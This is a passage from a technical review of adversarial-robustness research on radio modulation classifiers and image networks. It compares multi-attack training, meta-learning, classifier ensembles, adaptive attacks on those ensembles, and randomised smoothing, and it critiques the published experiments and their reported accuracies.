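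Fine-tuning the network on only the newest attack made it less robust to earlier ones. After training on spatial distortion, its accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. Dai and colleagues reduced this drop by penalising the largest distance an attack can move the network's output scores from their clean values. With the penalty, accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. They prove that, apart from a sampling error, the difference in loss between two attacks is at most proportional to the sum of these distances. Unlike the 2022 bound for unforeseen attacks, theirs does not require one threat set to contain the other.

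The table compares networks after training on all four attacks. The hours for the sequential methods include the initial training and all three updates.

| Training | Clean | Mean of four attacks | All four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst case | 84.3 | 54.2 | 37.4 | 61.1 |
| From scratch, average | 87.8 | 54.5 | 30.4 | 51.6 |
| From scratch, one attack at random | 86.3 | 54.3 | 30.8 | 13.2 |
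| Sequential, worst case | 83.6 | 57.7 | 36.0 | 26.8 |
| Sequential, one attack per batch | 86.6 | 54.4 | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Sequential, one attack per batch, with penalty | 87.6 | 58.9 | 34.9 | 26.9 |

Sequential training with the penalty takes less than half as long as worst-case training from scratch and comes within 2.5 points of its union accuracy. Sequential worst-case training without the penalty takes the same time and scores one point higher on union accuracy but four points lower on clean accuracy. Drawing attacks at random does as well as averaging over them in a quarter of the time, although it did much worse in Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier comparison with four attacks. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch beat the sequential approach.

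A network trained only on $\ell_2$ attacks had 31.3% union accuracy over all four attacks with the penalty and 1.2% without it. Most of the later protection was therefore present before the network trained on any other attack. The effect depends heavily on the penalty's weight. A similar network had 48.2% accuracy under spatial distortion at full weight and 17.4% at half weight. Dai and colleagues tested spatial distortion with only 20 search steps, so a more thorough search might reduce these figures.

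### Mixtures in radio training

Radio researchers have seldom trained one network on several attacks. Baishya and Manoj trained on a mixture of FGSM and PGD examples, but used only one norm. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) fine-tunes on one attack at a time, using FGSM, BIM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner examples, and tests each resulting network on all four. Fine-tuning on PGD gave the paper's defence the best average accuracy. If this holds more widely, choosing one strong attack may matter more than collecting many weak ones.

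In *Design method for signal modulation recognition oriented to adversarial robustness*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe "hybrid signal adversarial training", which mixes signals rather than attacks. They add two training signals together in random proportions, weight the loss for the two labels in the same proportions, and compute PGD perturbations on the mixtures. They also replace cross-entropy with a hinge loss, which is zero once the correct class leads every other class by at least 1. Their data come from Panoradio HF, a set of simulated shortwave signals in 18 transmission modes.

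| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 19.8 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| FGSM | 84.2 | 51.6 | 10.2 | 8.9 |
| PGD | 86.5 | 56.3 | 42.3 | 42.0 |
| Hybrid signals, PGD | 90.7 | 61.5 | 51.6 | 48.7 |

The second row is the clearest radio example of a network that resists the algorithm it trained on and fails against another. The PGD-trained network even resists FGSM better than the FGSM-trained one. This matches the image results on one-step training if both attacks had the same perturbation limit, but the paper is unclear about that. In its formula, 0.5 is the size of one step, while in its description of the experiment, 0.5 is the perturbation limit. If 0.5 is the step size, 20 steps could produce a perturbation up to 20 times as large as FGSM's. However, the PGD-trained network has almost the same accuracy under 7 and 20 steps, which would be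 surprising if the longer attack could use much larger perturbations.

Mixing and the hinge loss work best together. Compared with ordinary PGD training, mixing alone raises clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD by about 1.7 points each. The hinge loss alone lowers both slightly, but the combination raises them by 4.2 and 6.7 points.

Gradient masking may explain part of the gain under attack. If the test attack uses the same hinge loss as training, its gradient is zero for every signal whose correct class outscores the others by more than 1, and PGD cannot start. Testing with an attack that uses a different loss, or with perturbations from another network, would settle this. The experiment also includes no unseen type of attack, so it is evidence that hybrid signals improve the accuracy obtained from PGD training, but little evidence that they improve generalisation to other attacks.

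### How meta-learning uses many attacks

In *Adaptive Meta-learning-based Adversarial Training for Robust Automatic Modulation Classification*, Bamdad, Owfi and Afghah (2025) train VT-CNN2 to learn quickly from few examples. They reason that a deployed classifier will meet new attacks, but its operator can collect only a few labelled examples of each and has little time for retraining.

In their method, a task is an attack algorithm paired with a substitute model. They used five algorithms: FGSM, PGD, the momentum iterative method, Carlini-Wagner and Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation. They trained eleven networks of different designs on clean RML2016.10a signals and ran each algorithm on each network. This gave $5\times11=55$ perturbed copies of the dataset, of which they used 50 for training and five for testing.

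1. Pick a task, for example PGD perturbations computed on a ResNet, and divide its signals into a support set and a query set.
2. **Inner update.** Copy the classifier's weights $\theta$ and train the copy briefly on the support set: $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{support}}(\theta)$.
3. Compute the loss of the updated copy on the query set, which it has not seen.
4. **Outer update.** Change the original weights so that the copy would have done better: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta L_{\text{query}}(\theta')$.
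5. Discard the copy and pick another task.

After deployment, only the inner update runs, on whatever labelled examples of the new attack the operator has.

The outer update is the expensive part, because $\theta'$ itself depends on $\theta$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{query}}(\theta')=(I-\alpha H)\,\nabla L_{\text{query}}\big|_{\theta'},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss at $\theta$. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) uses the whole expression. First-order MAML (FOMAML) leaves out $\alpha H$. Reptile takes several training steps on a task and then moves the original weights part of the way towards the result: $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\epsilon(\theta'-\theta)$.

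If $\alpha=0$, the copy equals the original and MAML becomes ordinary training on one randomly chosen attack at a time. If $\alpha>0$, MAML trains for low loss *after* adaptation, which can make the loss before adaptation higher. For example, with a single weight $\theta$, two attacks with losses $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $\tfrac52(\theta-1)^2$, and $\alpha=0.1$, ordinary training on both attacks settles at $\theta=0.83$ and MAML at $\theta=0.61$.

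| Training | Total loss before adaptation | Total loss after one inner update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, both attacks | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| MAML | 0.57 | 0.25 |

MAML gives less weight to the second attack because one update halves the error on it. The example has only one parameter, so it cannot be used to predict how a real network behaves, but it shows why a good result without adaptation is weak evidence for meta-learning itself.

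### Results on RML2016.10a

Bamdad and colleagues compared the meta-learned networks with one trained on clean signals and one trained adversarially on a single attack. To reach about the same accuracy on a new attack, the networks needed very different numbers of labelled examples:

| Training before deployment | Examples needed per class | Time before deployment | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
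| None | 320 | none | 11.6 s |
| Clean signals | 60 | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| Adversarial, one attack | 30 | 418 s | 1.4 s |
| FOMAML | 2 | 601 s | 0.4 s |
| Reptile | 2 | 609 s | 0.4 s |
| MAML | 2 | 899 s | 0.4 s |

The meta-learned networks did better with no new examples than the clean and adversarial networks did with ten per class. MAML did best with zero or two examples, and Reptile did slightly better than MAML with ten.

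The adversarial baseline looks weak. Its training took only 1% longer than training on clean signals, whereas recomputing PGD perturbations at every step would have taken several times as long. Bamdad and colleagues therefore almost certainly used stored perturbations, which protect poorly against newly computed ones. The meta-learned networks also had 50 perturbed copies of the dataset available, compared with one for the baseline, and the comparison of 2 examples with 30 does not account for that difference.

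### From RML2016.10a to RML2018.01a

In the November 2025 extension, Owfi and colleagues trained the networks on RML2016.10a as before but tested them on RML2018.01a, which has harder channels and longer signals. They used only the seven modulations that occur in both datasets. The table gives the share of signals that each network misclassified. Random guessing among the seven classes would misclassify $6/7\approx0.857$ of them.

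| Training on RML2016.10a | No adaptation | Fine-tuning, 10 per class | Domain adaptation, 10 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.857 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Clean signals | 0.796 | 0.638 | 0.561 |
| Adversarial | 0.660 | 0.580 | 0.520 |
| Meta-learning | 0.536 | 0.452 | 0.391 |

Domain adaptation adds a second classifier that predicts which dataset a signal came from, using the network's internal features. Training adjusts the features so that this classifier fails while the modulation classifier still succeeds, which makes the features similar across the two datasets. The method needs a few labelled signals from the new dataset and many unlabelled ones. In this experiment the unlabelled signals already contain the attacker's perturbations, so the network is trained on far more of the "unseen" attack than the figure of ten examples per class suggests.

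Meta-learning has the lowest error in every column, but its lead hardly changes between them. It is 12.4 points ahead of adversarial training before adaptation, 12.8 after fine-tuning and 12.9 after domain adaptation. Fine-tuning lowers the error by 8.4 points for the meta-learned network and by 8.0 for the adversarially trained one. If the outer update had trained the network to learn faster, its lead should grow with new examples. The network seems instead to have a better starting point, which ordinary training on the same 50 tasks might also provide.

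The meta-learned network's advantage in the number of examples needed was also smaller than in the first study. To reach similar accuracy by fine-tuning, it needed 8 examples per class, while the adversarially trained network needed 27. With domain adaptation, they needed 5 and 15 respectively.

The error of 0.536 also reflects both new perturbations and a new dataset, and Owfi and colleagues do not report the error on unattacked RML2018.01a signals. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better transfer between datasets rather than greater robustness. The researchers also do not explain how a network built for 128 pairs of samples processed signals with 1,024.

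### How new the test attacks were

Both studies describe the test attacks as unseen, and Owfi and colleagues call them "completely unseen during training". The test pairs of algorithm and substitute model were new, but every algorithm must have appeared in training. Each algorithm occurs in eleven of the 55 pairs and the test set holds only five pairs, so at least six pairs with each algorithm remained in training. Each substitute model occurs in five pairs, so every model also appeared in training unless all five test pairs used the same one. The test in the first study therefore resembles a familiar attack computed on a different network. The second study retrained the substitute models on RML2018.01a, which makes the perturbations newer but leaves the algorithms and network designs the same.

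The attacks were also black-box and took no account of the defence, because the attacker computed every perturbation on a substitute model with ordinary training. Neither study reports the SPR. Ensemble adversarial training also trains on perturbations from fixed networks, and white-box PGD defeats it on images. Neither study rules out the same outcome for radio signals.

The first study compares meta-learning on 50 attacks with ordinary training on one, and the extension does not state how many attacks its adversarial baseline was trained on. Neither comparison can therefore separate the benefit of varied attacks from that of the meta-learning update. Bamdad and colleagues object that an earlier radio defence, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues presented as meta-learning in 2022, merely averages the loss over several tasks. Their own experiment does not include such a method as a baseline, though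 it would have helped separate the two effects.

The missing control, which would take little compute, is to train VT-CNN2 on the same 50 tasks with $\alpha=0$, using the same number of signals and the same training time as MAML. If this network matched the meta-learned ones before adaptation but did worse after adapting to a few new examples, the varied attacks would explain the meta-learned networks' advantage before adaptation, and meta-learning would explain their faster adaptation. If it matched them in both tests, the outer update would add nothing.

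To test how well the classifier handles new algorithms, the experimenter could leave out all eleven pairs with one algorithm, train on the other 44, and repeat this for each of the five algorithms. Leaving out Carlini-Wagner and the universal perturbation would be most informative, because FGSM, PGD and the momentum method are similar, all following the sign of a gradient within an $\ell_\infty$ limit. A final test would run $\ell_2$ PGD on the finished network itself at a stated SPR, and again after each adaptation, since an attacker who can observe the classifier's outputs can also update a substitute model.

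## Trials of ensembles

The meta-learning studies took their training perturbations from eleven substitute models. Image researchers had already trained one network on perturbations from several others in 2017, and called this ensemble adversarial training. The other networks only supply training examples, and the finished classifier is a single network. A classifier ensemble instead keeps several networks in use and combines their outputs, in the hope that no single perturbation will fool enough of them to change the combined output. It need not involve adversarial training.

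### One network trained on perturbations from several

Tramèr and colleagues designed the method to prevent gradient masking. For each batch of ImageNet photographs, they randomly picked either the network in training or one of two or three pretrained networks. They then ran a one-step attack on that network and replaced half of the batch with the perturbed images. Because the pretrained networks' weights are fixed, training cannot weaken the perturbations they produce.

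The trained networks were tested on perturbations generated with networks that had supplied no training examples. The table gives error rates in per cent under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16/256. The transferred attacks included FGSM and PGD, and the last column shows the error rate for the most damaging one.

| Network | Source of training perturbations | No attack | White-box, one step | Worst transferred attack |
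|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3 | Itself | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3 | Itself and two others | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3 | Itself and three others | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself and two others | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

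The extra sources cut the error under transferred attacks by about seven points and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Adding a third outside source for Inception v3 cut that error by only another 0.6 points and made the white-box result 13 points worse. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from decoupling the perturbations from the network being trained, and only marginally from the variety of the perturbations.

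Stronger white-box attacks still worked. A one-step attack that starts with a small random step fooled the Inception v3 trained on its own perturbations 64.8% of the time, and it was about as successful against the networks also trained on perturbations from other models.

A public contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference tested the method against attackers without access to the network. The Inception ResNet ranked first among 70 entries in the opening round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on deliberately easy images. Tramèr and colleagues then released it, and most of the final entries built on it. The overall winner also averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly altered each image before passing it to the released network.

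The theoretical guarantee for ensemble adversarial training assumes that future attacks are not much stronger than those used in training, but transferred attacks have since become stronger. In 2017, attacking the average of three outside networks did no more damage than attacking each separately. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) averages the outputs of two source networks and looks for perturbations in regions where the loss is high and flat. It reports large gains over earlier transferred attacks, including against three adversarially trained networks.

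*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested the effect of training networks that recognise faked images on more varied perturbations. Adding more attacks and source networks to the training improved robustness to transferred attacks, but could not fully make up for a difference between the training and test data. A radio classifier will usually face such a difference because its channel changes.

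### A receiver with time-domain and frequency-domain networks

The best-developed classifier ensemble for modulation classification comes from Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*. Half of its networks read I/Q samples. The others read the signal's discrete Fourier transform, which describes the same signal as a sum of frequencies. If $r[k]$ is the complex sample at time $k$ and the signal has 128 samples, the value at frequency $p$ is

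$$R[p]=\sum_{k=0}^{127} r[k]\,e^{-j2\pi pk/128}.$$

Sahay and colleagues first trained single networks of four designs in each domain: fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, and a convolutional-recurrent hybrid. They used only four modulations from each of two datasets, at an SNR of 18 dB, where most of these networks exceed 98% accuracy without an attack. They name one dataset as RML2016.10a, but they report 6,000 signals per modulation at a single SNR, which matches the related dataset RML2016.10b that they had used in an earlier conference paper.

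The trials considered two attackers with partial knowledge of the receiver. One knows that the receiver uses I/Q samples but not its network design, and the other knows the design but not the input domain. The attacks were FGSM and BIM, both with an $\ell_2$ limit on the perturbation and no channel between attacker and receiver.

A perturbation always did less damage to a network of another design than to the one the attacker had computed it on. BIM perturbations computed on any of the other three designs had almost no effect on the hybrid network when they were weaker than the noise.

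Changing the domain could have an even larger effect. On the first dataset, a time-domain FGSM attack at 13 dB SPR cut the time-domain convolutional network's accuracy to 39.1%, but left its frequency-domain counterpart at 89.5%. A frequency-domain attack cut the hybrid network's accuracy to 31.0% and left the time-domain version at 94.3%. The protection was less consistent on the second dataset, RML2018.01a. The table gives accuracy on that dataset, in per cent, at 8 dB SPR.

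| Design | Time-domain FGSM: time network | Frequency network | Frequency-domain BIM: frequency network | Time network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 51.7 | 70.7 | 43.0 | 63.6 |
| Convolutional | 43.8 | 87.2 | 61.5 | 74.2 |
| Recurrent | 54.2 | 85.6 | 68.0 | 74.7 |
| Hybrid | 25.9 | 40.4 | 15.4 | 63.4 |

Some of the attacks were suspiciously weak even on the network they targeted. The convolutional frequency network had 62.1% accuracy under BIM at 18 dB SPR and 61.5% at 8 dB, where the perturbation had ten times the power. Because the extra power barely lowered accuracy, BIM was probably failing to find effective perturbations. Such weak perturbations are a lenient test of whether attacks transfer to other networks.

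### Why the domain matters

The Fourier transform does not weaken a perturbation. Dividing the sum above by $\sqrt{128}$ gives an orthogonal transform $U$ of the 256 I and Q values. $U$ preserves energy, so the SPR is the same in both domains. It is also linear, so a perturbation $\delta$ reaches the frequency network as $U\delta$, whatever the signal.

What changes is the direction in which each network is vulnerable. Let $a$ be the gradient of the time network's loss with respect to its input, and $b$ the gradient of the frequency network's loss with respect to its own input. Against the time network, the best small $\ell_2$ perturbation is $\delta=\varepsilon a/\|a\|_2$. It changes the frequency network's loss by approximately

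$$(U\delta)^{\top}b=\delta^{\top}(U^{\top}b)=\varepsilon\,\|b\|_2\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $a$ and $U^{\top}b$. An attacker who knew the frequency network could raise its loss by the full $\varepsilon\|b\|_2$ with the same power, by transmitting a perturbation along $U^{\top}b$. Two unrelated directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/16 in size, so a transferred perturbation can lose most of its effect.

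Convolutional networks could develop different gradients in the time and frequency domains because their filters combine neighbouring values. In the time domain, a filter five values wide covers five successive samples and can detect the transition from one symbol to the next. In the frequency domain, the same filter covers five neighbouring frequencies, each of which depends on all 128 samples. A fully connected network does not treat neighbouring values specially, and its first layer could incorporate the transform into its weights, so it should gain less protection from a change of domain. Under time-domain FGSM it did gain less than the convolutional network, 19 points against 43, but the hybrid gained only 14 despite its convolutional layers, so filter shape is at best part of the explanation.

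The transform, when divided by $\sqrt{128}$, preserves energy but not an $\ell_\infty$ limit. A perturbation that adds the same $\varepsilon$ to every I sample becomes a single frequency value of about $11\varepsilon$. Without the division, the transform raises all energies by 21 dB, which matters when an experimenter sets the attack's power. Sahay and colleagues use the unscaled transform with the same power limit in both domains, so their frequency-domain attacks may have been weaker than stated.

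### The ensemble under transferred attacks

The full receiver averages the outputs of eight convolutional or hybrid networks, four in each domain. Sahay and colleagues trained each network with thirty noisy copies of every signal. The attacker did not know the networks' designs or domains, and computed every perturbation on VT-CNN2. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the first dataset. The BIM attack has an SPR of 10 dB, while the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed SPR.

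| Receiver | BIM, time domain | Carlini-Wagner, time domain | Carlini-Wagner, frequency domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2, no defence | 22.2 | 16.5 | 11.9 |
| Ensemble with one design and one domain | 25.9 | 75.3 | 36.9 |
| Training on noisy copies | 47.9 | 96.4 | 40.2 |
| Autoencoder pre-training | 65.3 | 87.0 | 94.0 |
| Time-and-frequency ensemble | 90.5 | 99.7 | 99.6 |

Averaging several similar networks barely helps against BIM, so most of the benefit must come from the differences between networks. However, the experiment does not show how much of this benefit needs an ensemble. None of the eight members is a VT-CNN2, whereas the members of the ordinary ensemble probably are, judging by how closely its scores follow VT-CNN2's in other tests. The experiment also did not test a single frequency-domain network under the same attack. Such a network alone kept 89.5% accuracy under a somewhat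 weaker time-domain attack.

The Carlini-Wagner figures in the table make every defence look stronger than it is, because minimal perturbations transfer poorly, as Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler found with DeepFool. Sahay and colleagues also raised the attack's confidence setting, which should push perturbations further past VT-CNN2's decision boundary and help them transfer. In the time domain, the attack's search for perturbations then began to fail, and VT-CNN2's accuracy rose from 16.5% to 94.1%. In the frequency domain, the attack still worked on VT-CNN2, which had 18.4% accuracy at the highest setting, while the ensemble had 98.2%. The frequency-domain result is therefore the better evidence that the ensemble resists perturbations from this one source.

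On RML2018.01a the ensemble did about as well as autoencoder pre-training. Sahay and colleagues did not compare it with adversarial training on either dataset.

### Attacking every member at once

An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack with knowledge of the defence, has no need to rely on transfer. If $f_i$ are the time networks and $g_i$ the frequency networks, the receiver's output is

$$F(x)=\tfrac18\sum_{i=1}^{4}\big[f_i(x)+g_i(Ux)\big].$$

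$F$ is a differentiable function of the transmitted samples, so the attacker can include the Fourier transform as a fixed layer and run PGD on $F$. Each step requires computing gradients for all eight networks.

A linear estimate shows how much the ensemble could still gain. Suppose that $N$ members have the same margin and mutually orthogonal gradients of equal length. The gradient of their average is then shorter by a factor of $\sqrt N$, and the attacker needs $N$ times the power for the same effect. With eight such members, the attacker would need 9 dB more power, which would make the ensemble a worthwhile defence. If networks in the same domain share a gradient and only the gradients of the two domains are orthogonal, the gain is 3 dB.

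Image ensembles have usually given modest gains of this kind, or none. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combined defences with full knowledge of each:

- One flags an image if the classifier's answer changes when the image has fewer colours or less sharpness. On handwritten digits, fooling the combination took a perturbation 23% larger in $\ell_2$ norm than fooling the colour reduction alone.
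- One combines a general classifier with specialists for easily confused classes. The perturbation had to be 81% larger than for a single network, or about 5 dB.
- One rejects an image if any of three unrelated detectors objects. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had to be about 60% larger than with no detector, or about 4 dB, and people still could not see it.

The detectors also shared weaknesses. Depending on the pair, between 18% and 96% of the perturbations that evaded one detector also evaded the other.

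Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke three ensembles that had looked much stronger. In one, each network learns to split the classes into two groups in a different way, and the combined answers form an error-correcting code. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.031. The implementation took logarithms of saturated outputs, which made the gradients numerically useless. Removing that step and repeating the attack for every wrong class brought accuracy below 5%. A second ensemble takes a majority vote among networks that store their weights at different numerical precision. PGD on the average of their probabilities cut its accuracy to 1.5%, even though the defence does not use that average.

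Among image classifiers, the closest parallel to the receiver is an ensemble whose members see differently transformed inputs. *ATHENA* (2020) builds one by training each member on its own transformed copy of the data. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) designs adaptive attacks on such ensembles and concludes that the ensembles do not provide the expected robustness.

Standard attack packages can miss such failures. A more recent defence combines the evidence from several layers of one network at several noisy image resolutions. Its combination rule discounts any single overconfident layer. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 61.8% under AutoAttack in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They then replaced the combination rule with a plain average, computed perturbations on that version, and transferred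 them to the real defence. When they also averaged gradients over the defence's random noise and searched for longer, accuracy fell to 11.3%. The first version of their report exaggerated the failure because a bug allowed perturbations ten times too large. They now advise saving the finished adversarial examples and checking their size with a separate program.

### Training the members to differ

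Defenders have replied by training ensemble members to have different weaknesses. As *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) explains, the aim is that an adversarial example should transfer to only a few of them. Four methods recur in this literature, and *Learning from Peers* (2025) and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) summarise them:

- ADP rewards members for disagreeing about the wrong classes. Two networks might both identify a signal as QPSK, but one would rank BPSK second and the other 16QAM.
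- GAL reduces the overlap between the sets of perturbations that fool different members.
- TRS makes the members' loss gradients dissimilar and their losses smooth.
- DVERGE isolates the fragile features that each member relies on and trains the ensemble so that its members share fewer of them.

ADP was the third ensemble in the 2020 study. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48% under ten-step attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.01. When Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and with three attempts per image to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, reduced it to zero. The original attacks had failed because they stopped too early, not because the training had made the gradients misleading.

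An attacker can defeat an averaging ensemble by fooling only a minority of its members. Suppose two networks give the right class a probability of 55% and a wrong class 45%, while a third gives them 5% and 95%. The average favours the wrong class by 62% to 38%, although two of the three networks are right. *MORA* (2022) uses an attack that gives more weight to the members whose gradients are most useful at each stage. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the accuracy of most of the diversity-trained ensembles in the paper to about 0%.

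Making each member more robust can also reduce the ensemble's diversity. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that limiting how fast each network's output can change made the networks individually more robust but also more alike, so perturbations transferred between them more easily. Its remedy, LOTOS, reduces this transfer and improves robustness to black-box attacks and random noise. Other work, including *Learning from Peers*, adds adversarial training to the ensemble so that its members have some robustness of their own, rather than relying on the attacker failing to fool them all at once.

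No published study up to late 2026 seems to have tested a radio ensemble with an adaptive attack. Sahay and colleagues expect their receiver to resist perturbations crafted on other substitute networks, including its own members, but they tested only VT-CNN2. An attacker without access to the receiver could train one network on samples and another on their Fourier transform, then attack the average of the two. The attacker would need no secret information, since the transform is standard and both datasets are public. Running that attack and white-box PGD on $F$, at SPRs from 10 to 20 dB, would show how much of the ensemble's 90.5% accuracy depends on the attacker's choice of VT-CNN2. A single PGD-trained network with the same four modulations would be the natural baseline.

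## Trials of defences that need no attack examples

Sahay and colleagues trained their ensemble without adversarial examples, and four other kinds of defence also need none. A receiver can classify many noisy copies of a signal and take a vote, denoise the signal first, compress it to a short code, or refuse to classify signals that look unusual. These methods cannot overfit to a training attack because they are not trained on one. They can still fail against an attacker who knows about them, so it matters whether the test perturbations were designed to defeat the whole defence or only the classifier behind it.

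### How randomised smoothing gives a guarantee

In randomised smoothing, the receiver adds fresh Gaussian noise to a signal many times, runs an ordinary classifier $f$ on every noisy copy and gives the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each I and Q value, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+n)=c\big),\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that this answer cannot change within a certain $\ell_2$ distance of $x$, called the certified radius. The argument for two classes is as follows.

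1. Suppose $f$ assigns class A to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and $p_A$ is more than one half. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the centre of the noise cloud from $x$ to $x+\delta$.
2. Among all classifiers with this $p_A$, look for the one on which the move does the most damage. An argument similar to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about optimal statistical tests, shows that its boundary is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$, with class A on the near side.
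3. A share $p_A$ of the original cloud lies on the near side, so the boundary is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away from $x$. After the move, the share on the near side is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$.
4. Class A keeps its majority while this share exceeds one half, which means while $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

With more classes, let $p_B$ be the share of the runner-up. The radius is then

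$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

For example, take an RML2016.10a signal with a total energy of 1 and set $\sigma=0.02$. The noise energy over the signal's 256 numbers is $256\times0.02^2\approx0.10$, which is 10 dB below the signal. If the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies as BPSK, the two-class formula gives $R=0.02\times2.33\approx0.047$. No perturbation with an SPR above 26.6 dB can then change the answer.

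A 20 dB certificate is much harder to get because it needs a radius of 0.1. At the same 99%, the noise has to rise to $\sigma=0.043$, only 3 dB below the signal. The noise energy has to be $d/\Phi^{-1}(p_A)^2$ times that of the certified perturbation, where $d$ is the number of I and Q values. At 99%, this ratio is 17 dB for the short signals and 26 dB for those of RML2018.01a. A 20 dB certificate for the latter would therefore need noise stronger than the signal. Longer signals tolerate more noise because they contain more symbols, much as Cohen and colleagues observe for high-resolution images. But dense constellations such as 256QAM would be hard to recognise under that much noise.

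The proof uses only the length of $\delta$, so the guarantee within the radius holds whether FGSM, a generator or an attacker with full knowledge of the defence produced the perturbation. It also holds if a channel rotated the perturbation on the way, since rotation preserves the $\ell_2$ norm. There is no guarantee beyond the radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that for every longer perturbation, there is some classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed answer changes. The actual network may resist that perturbation, but the vote shares are not enough to prove it. The certificate covers fading or a timing error in the transmitter's own signal only if the resulting change is smaller than $R$.

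A certified answer can also be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a stated size. For ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues obtained 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Certifying the larger radius took four times as much noise, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44%.

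The guarantee is weaker against attackers with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) states that its $\ell_2$ certificate is not a full certificate against the $\ell_\infty$ attacks it considers. For an input of 256 numbers, a certified $\ell_2$ radius $R$ covers every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation only up to a limit of $R/16$. This matters less for radio, where an $\ell_2$ limit is a limit on power.

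In practice the receiver estimates $p_A$ by counting votes and uses a cautious lower bound, so the number of copies limits the radius. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), a radius of $4\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence requires about 100,000 copies. Random votes also make the defence harder to test. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) points out that any perturbation may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

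### Smoothing on radio signals

Kim and colleagues tried smoothing on VT-CNN2 in two stages. They first added ten noisy copies of each signal to the training data. With noise at $\sigma=0.001$ or $0.005$, the new network was more accurate than the original at every perturbation strength they tested. They think the extra data helped because the network has more weights than the training set has signals. With noise at $\sigma=0.01$, the new network was more accurate than the original against strong perturbations but less accurate against weak ones.

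The second stage also included a vote at test time among the classifier's labels for 20 noisy copies of each signal ($\sigma=0.001$). An attack had caused the classifier to label one 64QAM signal as 16QAM. In the vote, 14 copies were labelled 64QAM and six 16QAM. This majority is not significant at 95% confidence ($p=0.115$), so the receiver gave no label. For another 64QAM signal, which an attack had caused to be labelled 8PSK, all 20 copies were labelled 64QAM.

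Kim and colleagues computed no radius for the second result, though they call it certified. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) lists prediction and certification as separate procedures, and this vote is only prediction, which tests whether 64QAM is the most common answer. Even a unanimous vote of 20 supports at most the bound $p_A\geq0.86$ at 95% confidence, and so a radius of at most $1.1\sigma$. That is an SPR of 59 dB if each signal has a total energy of 1, as O'Shea and West describe, or 39 dB by the conversion that Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler used for the same dataset. Most attacks in the radio literature are at 10 to 20 dB.

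Bahramali and colleagues used the same voting rule against their generator's perturbations. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

| Copies | $\sigma$ | Accuracy when it answers | Signals answered | Correct, of all signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 25.8% | 25.8% | 6.6% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 16.0% | 53.2% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 88.0% | 29.8% | 26.3% |
| 20 | 0.001 | 81.9% | 47.1% | 38.6% |
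| 10 | 0.0001 | 87.7% | 32.4% | 28.4% |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 89.99% | 49.76% | 44.8% |

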